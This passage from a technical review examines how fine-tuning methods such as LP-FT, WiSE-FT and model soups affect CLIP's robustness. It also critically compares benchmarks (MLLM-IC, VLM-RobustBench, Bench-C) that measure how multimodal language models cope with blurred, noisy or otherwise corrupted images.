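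In a toy model of the effect, the encoder computes b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ and the classification layer multiplies the result by v. Pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to 1, and the right output is x₁ + x₂, so v should be 1. Fine-tuning starts with v = 0 and takes very small steps on images where x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Gradient descent raises v and b₁ together until their product is 1, at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27, while b₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is always zero. On a shifted image with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model therefore outputs 0.79 instead of 1.

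Kumar's remedy, LP-FT, trains the classification layer alone (linear probing) before fine-tuning the whole model. In the toy model, v reaches 1 in the first stage, leaving no error for the second stage to correct.

LP-FT did little for CLIP in later tests. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues trained CLIP on one DomainNet image style, such as photographs, sketches, paintings or clip art, and tested it on the others. Average accuracy was 60.0% with LP-FT, 61.5% with ordinary fine-tuning and 70.1% for zero-shot CLIP.

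*Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called ImageNet-RIB. It fine-tunes a model on one of eight ImageNet variants, measures the average change in accuracy on the other seven, and repeats this for each variant. A CLIP model pretrained on LAION-2B, a set of two billion web images, lost 38.1 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 37.1 with LP-FT. The model already had a classification layer trained on ImageNet, so a randomly initialized layer can't explain the loss.

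Fine-tuning may also change the cues the encoder uses. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* cites a finding by Tu and colleagues that fine-tuning can weaken CLIP's helpful tendency to recognise objects by shape. Hwang and colleagues also found one layer that changed unusually much during fine-tuning, but freezing it increased the average loss to 50.1 points. They did not determine the mechanism.

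### WiSE-FT: averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman and colleagues proposed keeping part of the original model. Their method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes CLIP as usual and then averages each weight with its original value:

θ = (1 − α) θ_zero-shot + α θ_fine-tuned

α sets how far each weight moves from its value before fine-tuning towards its value after, so a weight that went from 0.2 to 0.6 is set to 0.3 at α = 0.25. α = 0 gives the zero-shot model and α = 1 the fine-tuned one. Raising α generally favours the new task over the original model's robustness, but a value in between can outperform both models. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the task. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than either model.

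If only the classification layer has changed, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs, which helps when the models make different mistakes. If all layers have changed, the two may not be equivalent, and averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a useless network. Averaging works here because the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights.

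WiSE-FT was 4 to 6 points more accurate than earlier methods on five natural shifts from ImageNet. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues' comparison includes a failure. The iWildCam rows give F1 scores for identifying animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and the DomainNet rows give accuracy.

| Training and test images | Zero-shot (α = 0) | WiSE-FT (α = 0.5) | Fine-tuned (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
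| DomainNet: train on photographs, test on other styles | 65.8 | 68.9 | 60.2 |
| DomainNet: train on sketches, test on other styles | 72.8 | 75.2 | 62.4 |
| iWildCam: familiar locations | 11.5 | 38.6 | 46.5 |
| iWildCam: new locations | 12.7 | 31.1 | 36.4 |

On DomainNet the average beats both models. On iWildCam, where zero-shot CLIP is very weak, averaging gives up part of what fine-tuning gained. (The paper calls the iWildCam scores macro-F1 in one table and micro-F1 in another, but the zero-shot scores match, so the measure is probably the same.)

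Averaging can still help when the zero-shot model is weak. Wortsman and colleagues reported that averaging with α = 0.5 scored 6.2 points higher than fine-tuning alone at new iWildCam locations. They mainly used a larger CLIP model, and the two papers' training methods also differ. In the case where averaging failed, the score fell at familiar locations too, so the drop would have shown up on an ordinary validation set.

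Averaging also works badly when fine-tuning has badly damaged the new model. On ImageNet-RIB, an equal mix of the original and fine-tuned LAION-2B models still lost 21.6 points. The best mix lost only 2.4 points, but it was 90% original model, and Hwang and colleagues chose that proportion using the test results.

### Other ways to stay close to the original

FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain") keeps CLIP's contrastive loss, turning each label into a caption and training the image and text encoders to match images with captions. Later comparisons gave mixed results. FLYP averaged 63.7% on DomainNet, slightly above ordinary fine-tuning, but scored 30.4 at new iWildCam locations, compared with 36.4 for ordinary fine-tuning. On ImageNet-RIB, it barely reduced the loss of robustness in large CLIP models.

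A model soup averages the weights of several fine-tuned models. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues used five, which required five training runs. Their soup reached an average accuracy of 60.0% on four natural shifts from ImageNet, compared with 56.5% for one fine-tuned model and 59.1% for zero-shot CLIP.

Regularisation instead discourages the model from changing too much during fine-tuning. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier training, while learning without forgetting (LwF) keeps the model's outputs close to those of the original model. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) describes a variant in which a WiSE-FT average acts as the teacher for a new round of fine-tuning. The variant did better than ordinary fine-tuning but worse than the paper's own method.

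GMixout, introduced by Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, combines averaging and regularisation in one training run. It trains a random tenth of the weights for many steps while holding the rest at reference values. It then moves the reference halfway towards the new weights and picks another random tenth. GMixout averaged 60.7% on the four ImageNet shifts, the best result in the comparison, but its scores on ImageNet-R (71.6%) and ImageNet-A (47.2%) were below zero-shot CLIP's. Its higher average came from ImageNetV2 and sketches.

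### Where fine-tuning improves accuracy on corrupted images

Nearly all the evidence for these methods so far concerns natural shifts. Wortsman and colleagues chose these shifts because they considered them more representative of the real world when nobody is attacking the model. That is a weak reason to leave out corruption, since blur and sensor noise also occur without an attacker.

Fine-tuning on all of ImageNet greatly improves CLIP's accuracy on corrupted images. Hwang and colleagues tested public ViT-B/16 models in both zero-shot and ImageNet-fine-tuned versions:

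| Pretraining data | ImageNet (zero-shot / fine-tuned) | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 64.4% / 85.3% | 38.2% / 62.6% | 73.5% / 65.9% |
| LAION-2B | 70.2% / 85.5% | 43.0% / 63.0% | 80.6% / 68.8% |

Fine-tuning hurt recognition of artwork but added 20 points or more on corrupted photographs. The OpenAI model also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy on corrupted images, 73% compared with 59% before. Some of the gain may come from image alterations used during fine-tuning. The gain also doesn't put CLIP ahead of conventional classifiers. One classifier pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K set scored 84.5% on clean images and 66.5% on ImageNet-C, helped by training that included brightness and contrast changes.

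Aminbeidokhti and colleagues found a similar gain on the small images of CIFAR-100. They fine-tuned CLIP on clean images and tested it on CIFAR-100-C at severity 5:

| Method | Clean | Corrupted | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 64.3% | 33.3% | 52% |
| Linear probing | 74.1% | 42.9% | 58% |
| LP-FT | 74.6% | 43.0% | 58% |
| LoRA | 89.9% | 55.0% | 61% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.7% | 57.6% | 64% |
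| GMixout | 90.9% | 62.1% | 68% |
| Model soup | 91.1% | 63.0% | 69% |

Gains on natural shifts may not carry over to corrupted images. LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, beat ordinary fine-tuning by 3.4 points on the four ImageNet shifts but trailed it by 2.6 on CIFAR-100-C, at almost the same clean accuracy. PACE and SoMA, which did very well on DomainNet, also trailed ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-100-C. The datasets differ, so the type of shift may not be the only reason. The model soup and GMixout did well on both types of shift. This comparison did not include WiSE-FT or FLYP.

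### Where it does harm

Further training on a small dataset can undo the gain. Hwang and colleagues took models already fine-tuned on ImageNet and trained them again on its 50,000 validation images, the clean originals of the images in ImageNet-C.

| Pretraining data | ImageNet-C before | ImageNet-C after |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 56.0% | 59.5% |
| ImageNet-21K | 66.5% | 69.7% |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 62.6% | 45.7% |
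| LAION-2B | 63.0% | 41.8% |

The two CLIP models reached 99.9% on the clean images, but learning the labels of those images didn't help them recognise corrupted copies. The conventional classifiers had also trained on the originals of the test images, which probably inflated their gains.

Fine-tuning on Stanford Cars, a narrower dataset of 196 car types, did even more damage. A smaller LAION-2B CLIP model's accuracy fell from 41.6% to 2.9% on ImageNet-C and from 66.6% to 6.8% on clean ImageNet photographs. The model had lost most of its ability to do the general task, and corruption was a minor part of the problem. A model pretrained on only 100 million LAION images fell much less, from 27.3% to 20.8% on ImageNet-C.

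These collapses depend heavily on the training settings. Hwang and colleagues mainly used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001. Switching to the AdamW optimiser at 0.00001, which is closer to common practice for CLIP, cut the LAION-2B model's average loss on ImageNet-RIB from 38.1 points to 4.8. The model still learned the new datasets almost perfectly. The ImageNet-RIB average mixes natural and synthetic shifts, so it doesn't show how much of the corruption loss remained. The severe losses are best read as a warning about aggressive training on small datasets.

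Keeping a fine-tuned model close to the original also protects its accuracy on corrupted images, but the model fits its training data less well. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the LAION-2B model on ImageNetV2 with the original settings, its ImageNet-C accuracy fell from 63.0% to 24.5%. EWC kept it at 51.4% and linear probing at 62.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning fitted all the training images, while EWC and linear probing fitted only about 83%.

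Weight averaging can also improve accuracy on corrupted images. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a conventional ImageNet classifier on ImageNet-R, which lowered its ImageNet-C accuracy from 54.6% to 53.9%. The WiSE-FT average of the original and fine-tuned models scored 58.7%. The CLIP models that Fridovich-Keil and colleagues described as effectively robust were averages of this kind too.

Two papers fine-tuned models on corrupted images. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) brought CLIP's vectors for JPEG-compressed images closer to those for the originals, with almost no change in zero-shot accuracy on clean images. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), fine-tuning a conventional classifier on either blur or noise gave little or no benefit on the other.

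## Benchmarks that corrupt the image and ask the same question again

The tests of CLIP-style encoders used fixed lists of class names, but people ask multimodal language models many kinds of questions. A blur that makes a street sign unreadable may leave the weather obvious. Researchers therefore take an existing set of questions, corrupt the images in software and ask the same questions again. The scene and the wording stay the same, so the difference between the two scores measures how much the corruption affected performance, provided that it hasn't also changed the right answer.

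### How the tests developed

An early benchmark of this kind, *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2023), compared 11 methods of adapting models to a particular task, including LoRA, prompts and adapters. It tested the adapted models on four vision-language datasets, using 96 visual corruptions as well as corrupted text. The results concern the choice of adaptation method more than the robustness of the models in general.

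MMCBench, which followed in 2024, measured how consistent a model's output stayed when its input was corrupted. A consistency score doesn't require an answer key, so it suits open-ended output such as captions. However, a model can still score well if it makes the same mistake on the clean and corrupted inputs.

Most benchmarks add one corruption at a time to a finished image file. *R-Bench* (2024) instead models the whole chain from camera to model, where an image can be damaged at several points. It compares 20 models on clean and distorted versions of the same images, in three types of task.

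In 2025, *Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions* applied 19 ImageNet-C corruptions to two established question sets. The resulting benchmarks are TextVQA-C, with questions about text in photographs, and GQA-C, with questions about objects and how they relate. Reading has since become a subject of its own, with benchmarks such as that of Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*

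Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2025) separated skills further in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*. Their benchmark, MLLM-IC, tests 34 capabilities under each of 40 types of corruption, so a developer can look up, for example, how blur affects object recognition. The paper's supplement reports results for 11 models on a reduced version with 50 questions per capability. The models averaged 65.0% on clean images.

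| Corruption group | Average accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 55.1% | 9.9 |
| Compression | 56.2% | 8.8 |
| Texture changes, such as sharpening | 56.7% | 8.3 |
| Noise | 58.0% | 7.0 |
| Local changes of shape | 59.3% | 5.7 |
| Occlusion | 61.5% | 3.5 |
| Weather | 61.9% | 3.1 |
| Colour | 63.2% | 1.8 |
| Geometric changes to the whole image | 63.9% | 1.1 |

Stronger models sometimes lost more accuracy than weaker ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 70.5% on clean images to 62.2% on corrupted ones, while the much smaller LLaVA-1.5 fell from 66.6% to 62.7%, slightly above GPT-4o. MiniGPT-4, an early open model, changed least, going from 27.7% to 28.3%. Both of its scores are close to what guessing would give on multiple-choice questions, so corruption could hardly lower its accuracy.

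The effect of a corruption also depended on the skill being tested. When blur increased from the lowest to the highest severity, the open model DeepSeek-VL lost 25% of its accuracy at recognising objects and their parts, but 17% at judging spatial relations.

Qiu and colleagues made a preliminary check of whether simulated damage resembles real damage. They added motion blur to 4,913 sharp photographs and compared the results with real blurred photographs from the same dataset. On a standard measure of the distance between image collections, the simulated blurred photographs were 15.9 from the real ones, while the sharp photographs were 22.9 from them. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the simulation is faithful. The distances show that the two kinds of blurred image look statistically similar, but they cover only one corruption at one strength and don't show that models make the same errors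 on both.

### VLM-RobustBench

The most detailed published results come from *VLM-RobustBench*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Of its 49 transformations, 42 have a low, a middle and a high severity, and the other seven, such as flipping the image, are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. The final version covers 15 models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The breakdowns below are from the preprint and, unless noted, cover nine open models that had to reply with a single letter.

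The nine models answered multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks. MMBench mostly tests perception, and the models scored between 85% and 91% on its clean images. MMMU-Pro has college-level questions that combine an image with subject knowledge, and they scored between 31% and 42% on it.

On MMBench, the three Qwen3-VL models lost the following numbers of points on average:

| Corruption | Low severity | Middle | High |
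|---|---|---|---|
| "Upsample" | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The other families showed much the same pattern. Across all nine models, low-severity glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points. High-severity upsampling hurt every model the most, lowering scores by up to 33.9 points. Cutting the brightness to a tenth turned a right answer into a wrong one on only 2.5% to 6.6% of questions, compared with 7.9% to 14.2% for low-severity glass blur.

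*VLM-RobustBench* concludes that current models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". It argues that models can cope with brightness changes or added noise because objects keep their outlines, but have trouble when a corruption moves or distorts those outlines. It proposes that this happens because rearranging the pixels inside a patch produces patterns unlike those the image encoder learned. The hypothesis is reasonable, but several of the results behind it have other possible explanations.

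#### What upsampling does to the image

The appendix describes upsampling as enlarging the image by interpolation, with factors of 1.5, 3 and 6. Gemma 3 lost 32.1 points at the highest setting. This loss is unexpected because interpolation fills in new pixels from their neighbours, which removes no detail, and Gemma 3 takes images at a fixed size, so it has to shrink the enlarged image again.

Loss of resolution doesn't explain this either. The benchmark has a separate "downsample" transformation, and shrinking images to 15% of their original scale lowered the four families' scores by only 5 to 10 points on average.

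The software may crop the enlarged image back to its original dimensions, which would fit the numbers. At a factor of 6, the crop would keep one thirty-sixth of the scene, and many questions would be about things no longer in the picture. The largest losses in the benchmark would then be due to missing content and would be weak evidence of sensitivity to resampling. The description in the appendix is too short to confirm or rule out cropping, so the 34-point figure is a poor guide to what happens when an app enlarges a photograph.

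#### Why weak glass blur does more harm than strong glass blur

Glass blur normally swaps nearby pixels at random, as frosted glass scatters light, and then smooths the result. In *VLM-RobustBench*, only the amount of smoothing changes with severity. At low severity the swapped pixels probably remain visible as a fine, jagged scramble, which stronger smoothing hides. The "low" setting would then be harder for a model because more of the scrambling is visible.

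This still supports the claim that scrambled edges hurt models more than smooth blur does, but it doesn't mean that models generally do worse on milder damage. Averaged across corruptions, the share of MMBench questions whose answers went from right to wrong rose from 1.8% at low severity to 3.4% at middle and 6.3% at high.

*VLM-RobustBench* also finds that a model's losses did not increase consistently with severity in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. Many of these reversals are probably due to chance. At low severity, the loss was 1 point or less for four-fifths of the model-corruption combinations on MMBench, and if the losses at all three severities were random variation around zero, they would be out of order five times in six.

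#### When the right answer changes

*VLM-RobustBench* reports that turning images upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, inverting their colours by 10.1 and mirroring them by 6.9. These drops may partly reflect wrong answer keys, because the benchmark marks answers against the original key and the edits can change the correct answer. For example, mirroring a photograph reverses the answer to a question about which of two people stands on the left, and inverting the colours can change the answer to a question about the colour of a car.

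Mirrored or upside-down text is also harder to read, so some of the loss in accuracy is real. A fair measure would exclude questions whose correct answers changed when the image was edited. Blur, noise and compression don't change the correct answer unless they are so strong that the question no longer has one.

### Measuring the loss against what the image contributed

A five-point loss means more if the image was worth only ten points to begin with. *VLM-RobustBench* therefore compares each loss with the no-image baseline, using two quantities:

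visual gain = accuracy on clean images − accuracy with no image

relative corruption error = accuracy lost to the corruption ÷ visual gain

A relative corruption error of 0% means the corruption did not reduce the model's performance, and 100% means the model did no better than it would have without the image.

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 90.2% on MMBench with clean images and about 42% with no images, a visual gain of 48.2 points. Upsampling at high severity lowered its score by 30.2 points, or 63% of the visual gain, a ratio called the relative corruption error. On MMMU-Pro, it scored 35.2% with a visual gain of only 11.4 points, and the same transformation lowered its score by about 9 points, or nearly 80% of the gain. The drop in points was more than three times as large on MMBench, but it was a smaller share of the visual gain.

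Visual gain averaged 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro across the nine models. At high severity, the relative corruption error averaged 9.7% on MMBench and 13.0% on MMMU-Pro across all corruptions. A typical severe corruption therefore removes about a tenth of what the image contributed, and only a few transformations produce relative errors of 60% or more.

Relative corruption error is unreliable when the visual gain is small. If Qwen3-VL-8B's no-image score on MMMU-Pro had been 2 points (about 11 questions) higher, its visual gain would have been 9.4 and its relative corruption error about 95%. For the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B, upsampling and elastic distortion each lowered the score by 7.4 points, giving relative corruption errors above 100%. The preprint calls these cases "truly adversarial", meaning that the damaged image was worse than no image, but chance differences on a few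 questions could also have produced that result.

### Perception and reasoning questions

*VLM-RobustBench* attributes the small visual gain on MMMU-Pro to language priors. This can only be part of the reason, because *MMMU-Pro* removed questions that text-only models could answer and added more answer options to make guessing harder. The models may also be unable to solve most of the questions even with a perfect image, in which case corrupting it would lower their accuracy only slightly.

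Results for "thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL, which write out long reasoning before they answer, support this second reading. The 8B thinking model scored 50.0% on clean MMMU-Pro images, while the version that answers directly scored 35.2%. High-severity upsampling lowered the thinking model's score by 23.1 points and the direct version's by about 9. Across all 133 settings, the thinking model lost an average of 3.8 points and the direct version less than 1. The questions and images were the same, so MMMU-Pro evidently does depend on the image when a model can use it.

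Reasoning at length therefore made this model more accurate but also more sensitive to image corruption. On corrupted MMMU-Pro images, the thinking version still scored much higher on average than the non-thinking version. On MMBench, where both versions already scored around 90%, the thinking version lost an average of 3.0 points, about the same as the non-thinking version.

A LLaVA model with a SigLIP encoder shows the same contrast between the two kinds of question. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that the model's MMBench score at severity 3 ranged from 55.3 under blur to 63.4 under digital corruptions. Its score on MMMU, the easier predecessor of MMMU-Pro, ranged only from 33.0 to 34.2. A developer who tested this model on MMMU alone could conclude that the type of corruption doesn't matter.

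### Model family and size

*VLM-RobustBench* also calculates the summary score from ImageNet-C, with Gemma 3 12B instead of AlexNet as the reference model. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-30B scored 62.9, so it made about 63% as many errors as Gemma 3 on corrupted images, but it also made 63% as many on clean images. The table compares the two ratios for every model.

| Model | Accuracy on clean MMBench images | Errors on clean images (Gemma 3 = 100) | Errors on corrupted images (Gemma 3 = 100) |
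|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 63 | 63 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% | 67 | 71 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 79 | 78 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 79 | 78 |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5% | 78 | 79 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1% | 74 | 81 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6% | 91 | 92 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 93 | 98 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.3% | 100 | 100 |

For most models the last two columns are nearly equal, so the ranking mostly reflects general accuracy. Only InternVL3.5-8B, and to a lesser extent InternVL3.5-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, did noticeably worse on corrupted images than their clean scores would suggest. The model with the best clean accuracy was also the best on corrupted images, which makes choosing a model easier. This is not evidence that Qwen3-VL's design or training gives special protection against corruption.

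The families differ more clearly under particular corruptions. Under severe shot noise, Gemma 3 lost 12.9 points and the InternVL3.5 models lost 12.4, while Qwen3-VL lost 5.1 and Molmo2 lost 5.6. Under severe pixelation, InternVL3.5 lost 13.0 points and Qwen3-VL lost 6.1. An overall average hides these gaps, which are large enough to matter in uses such as a camera that works in low light. The families differ in encoder, training data and resolution, so the benchmark can't show which of these is responsible.

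Size made a smaller difference. On MMBench, the average loss shrank by about 0.4 points per tenfold increase in parameters in the Qwen3-VL family, 1.0 in Molmo2 and 1.4 in InternVL3.5. Each of these trends is based on two or three models, and InternVL3.5-14B had lower clean accuracy than InternVL3.5-8B. On MMMU-Pro, larger Qwen3-VL models lost more than smaller ones. They also scored higher on the clean images (31.5%, 35.2% and 40.7%, from smallest to largest), so they probably had more accuracy to lose, as the thinking models did.

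### Why the benchmarks disagree

Compression is the second most harmful group of corruptions in MLLM-IC but almost harmless in *VLM-RobustBench*. The most likely reason is that the two benchmarks compress images to different degrees. *VLM-RobustBench* stops at JPEG quality 20, which leaves most photographs easy to recognise. Qiu and colleagues divide any setting with a fixed range into five levels that span it. JPEG quality has a fixed range, so their highest levels may be much harsher. Their compression group may also include methods other than JPEG. The two results are compatible if JPEG compression does much harm only when it is extreme.

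For settings with no natural maximum, such as blur strength, Qiu and colleagues set the top severity at the strongest level at which a person can still recognise the image. "Severity 5" therefore means roughly the same thing across corruptions. *VLM-RobustBench* uses fixed parameter values instead, so its ranking of corruptions depends partly on the values chosen.

Benchmarks also disagree about how much geometric changes matter. These changes lowered scores by an average of 1.1 points in MLLM-IC. In *VLM-RobustBench*, flips lowered MMBench scores by 7 to 10 points, though rotation by 30 degrees was not among the five most harmful high-severity corruptions for any of the nine models. On scientific figures, rotation was the most damaging transformation that *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tested, with an average loss of 19.4 points. Rotation may do more harm there because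 reading a chart requires matching each label to its axis or line, while a tilted object is still easy to recognize. The tests may also have used different rotation angles.

Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs*, argue that explanations based only on language priors or weak use of the image do not account for such differences. They describe distinct failures for corruptions that damage shape and those that damage texture. If that is right, no single ranking of corruptions will hold for every task, since some questions depend on outlines and others on surface detail.

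Small samples add further noise to the rankings. To save computation, *VLM-RobustBench* uses a fifth of each benchmark, or 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro. At high severity on MMMU-Pro, an average of 4.5% of questions went from right to wrong and 2.8% from wrong to right, for a net loss of 1.7 points. For one model and one corruption, the 95% margin of error on such a difference is about ±2.3 points, so a gap of a point or two between corruptions is too small to rank them. Slight gains in accuracy under mild damage are also too small to distinguish from noise. *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs* (2025) examines these gains in more detail.

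### Newer commercial models

These benchmarks mostly cover open models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, because running 133 versions of every question through a commercial model is expensive. Two studies from August 2026 test larger and newer models, but on a narrower range of corruptions.

*Modality Fault Lines* (2026) corrupted the text, images and audio given to models that accept all three. When noise was added only to the images, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Flash ranged from 67.8% to 78.7%, depending on the setting. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus varied less, from 70.4% to 73.6%.

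*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* compared eight models on scientific figures, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-4o grading the answers. Noise had a negligible effect, while low contrast lowered scores by 4 to 7 points. Rotation lowered them by 19.4 points on average across all eight models, but some of these are much smaller than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the strongest models may have lost less. The errors were mainly omissions, references to the wrong label and mistaken descriptions of the figure's structure.

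The same study blurred selected parts of a figure. The top models lost 1 to 3 points when the rest of the figure gave enough information to work out the blurred part, and 8 to 10 points when it did not. GPT-5.2 scored 88.9 with recoverable parts blurred and 81.7 with unrecoverable ones. A benchmark that blurs the whole image mixes these two cases, so its average score depends on how many of its questions can be answered from the surviving context.

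## Confidence and accidental gains that accuracy does not show

Accuracy doesn't show how confident a model is in its wrong answers. Suppose blur lowers two models' accuracy by the same seven points. The first gives its new wrong answers low probabilities, so an application could detect the uncertainty and ask for another photograph. The second gives them the same 90% probability that it used to give the right answers. Accuracy also shows only the net change. A seven-point loss may mean that seven right answers in a hundred became wrong, or that twelve became wrong while five wrong answers became right.

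### A score for changes in confidence

*Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs* introduces Bench-C, a benchmark that measures both effects. The paper starts with about 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six existing benchmarks. Three small models answered them under 19 corruptions at five severities, and the paper drops the questions on which the answers did not vary with severity. It keeps 849 of the rest, favouring variable answers and a range of content. Thirteen other models then answered each question with the clean image and with 95 corrupted versions. Because the questions were selected this way, Bench-C overstates how often corruption changes an answer in ordinary use.

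The benchmark uses the probability that a model assigns to each option. Two quantities describe each answer:

C = 1 − p if the top answer is right, or p if it is wrong

S = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log K

C is the calibration error, where p is the probability of the top answer. S is the normalised entropy over the K options, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when the options share it equally. Writing ΔC and ΔS for the changes from the clean to the corrupted image, the Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) is

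RAS = −ΔC − [ΔC]₊[−ΔS]₊ − [ΔS]₊[−ΔC]₊

where [x]₊ means x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Higher scores are better. The middle term is an extra penalty for a model that becomes more certain while its calibration gets worse.

In one invented case, a model answers a question with two options. On the clean image it gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, so C is 0.4. On the corrupted image it gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.9, so C is 0.9 and ΔC is 0.5. The entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.47, a change of −0.50. The score is therefore −0.5 − 0.5 × 0.50 = −0.75. The table compares this case with three other invented ones.

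| Clean image | Corrupted image | ΔC | ΔS | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 on the right answer | 0.90 on the wrong answer | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.75 |
| 0.60 on the right answer | 0.55 on the wrong answer | +0.15 | +0.02 | −0.15 |
| 0.95 on the right answer | 0.55 on the right answer | +0.40 | +0.71 | −0.40 |
| 0.90 on the wrong answer | 0.60 on the wrong answer | −0.30 | +0.50 | +0.15 |

The first two cases lower accuracy by the same amount, but the score penalizes the confident error much more. The third case does not lower accuracy.

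The last two rows also show a weakness in the scoring. A model loses 0.40 if it becomes less confident in a right answer as the image gets worse, even though this may be sensible behaviour. If it becomes less confident in a wrong answer, it gets only half the credit, because the final term penalises loss of confidence. Both changes would be desirable in a system that should request a better photograph when its confidence is low.

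Qwen2.5-VL had the highest clean accuracy (66.7%), the largest accuracy loss (11.5 points) and the worst RAS (−0.118). mPLUG-Owl3 had the best RAS (−0.049) but scored only 46.5% on clean images. Ranking the 13 models by RAS instead of by accuracy lost moves none of them more than two places, so RAS adds little to comparisons of whole models, and the breakdown of individual answers is more useful.

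### Wrong answers that become right

Across all pairs of clean and corrupted images in Bench-C, 12.0% of answers changed from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right. On ordinary MMBench questions, *VLM-RobustBench* found changes from wrong to right in only 1.1% to 1.8% of cases, partly because its models had far fewer wrong answers before corruption.

The Bench-C figures allow a rough check on whether these recoveries are due to luck. The models changed their answer in about 24% of pairs, which leaves about 7% in which one wrong answer replaced another. So when a model changed a wrong answer, the new answer was right about 41% of the time. Choosing at random among the other three options of a four-option question would be right 33% of the time. The small excess is roughly what one would expect if the models were switching between two plausible options.

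Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, propose that some gains are real. They added noise, snow, fog and two kinds of blur to benchmark images, and some scores rose. LLaVA-1.5 gained an average of 1.08 points on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, and LLaVA-1.6 gained 0.35 points on the image questions in ScienceQA, which covers school science. They suggest that degradation can suppress irrelevant detail and focus the model's attention on what matters.

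Chance could explain most of these gains. The ScienceQA gain amounts to about seven questions out of roughly 2,000, and LLaVA-1.5 lost 0.29 points on the same questions. If the MathVista scores come from its usual 1,000-question test set, the 1.08-point gain is about 11 questions, and a score near 24% has a margin of error of about ±2.6 points. LLaVA-1.6's 4.2-point gain on MathVista under fog is harder to attribute to chance on its own, but it is the largest gain among the 105 comparisons in the main table.

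The choice of models matters too. LLaVA-1.5 got only 23.3% of MathVista questions right on clean images, so a random change to one of its answers was more likely to affect a wrong answer than a right one. Qwen2.5-VL-3B got 61.6% right on clean images and lost an average of 4.6 points under corruption. On TextVQA, which asks questions about text in images, every model tested lost accuracy under every corruption.

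Attention measurements also give only weak evidence that mild corruption helps by removing distractions. Xing and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5's attention over ScienceQA images generally became more concentrated as corruption increased. Average accuracy fell slightly for the same model and dataset, so tighter attention did not reliably bring better answers. In Bench-C, the improvement in RAS on initially wrong answers grew with severity, as did the losses on initially right ones. If removing distractions explained the improvement, it should have faded once the damage became severe. Bench-C interprets the pattern as instability.

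Some of the published numbers also need checking. For two Phi models, Xing and colleagues give fog scores identical to the clean ones in every subject category, which suggests that the scores were miscopied or the fog was never applied. They also report that restoration software often fails to help, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0% on ScienceQA's image questions after restoration for every type of corruption. Guessing would score higher, so a processing fault is a more likely cause than damage from the restoration.

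A better test would use half of the questions to pick the corruption that raises accuracy most, then check whether it also raises accuracy on the other half. Until someone finds a corruption that passes this test, deliberately degrading images to raise accuracy isn't worth trying.

### Stated and internal confidence

Developers can get two kinds of confidence value from a multimodal language model. Stated confidence is a number the model writes when prompted for one. Internal confidence is the probability the model assigned to the words or option it chose.

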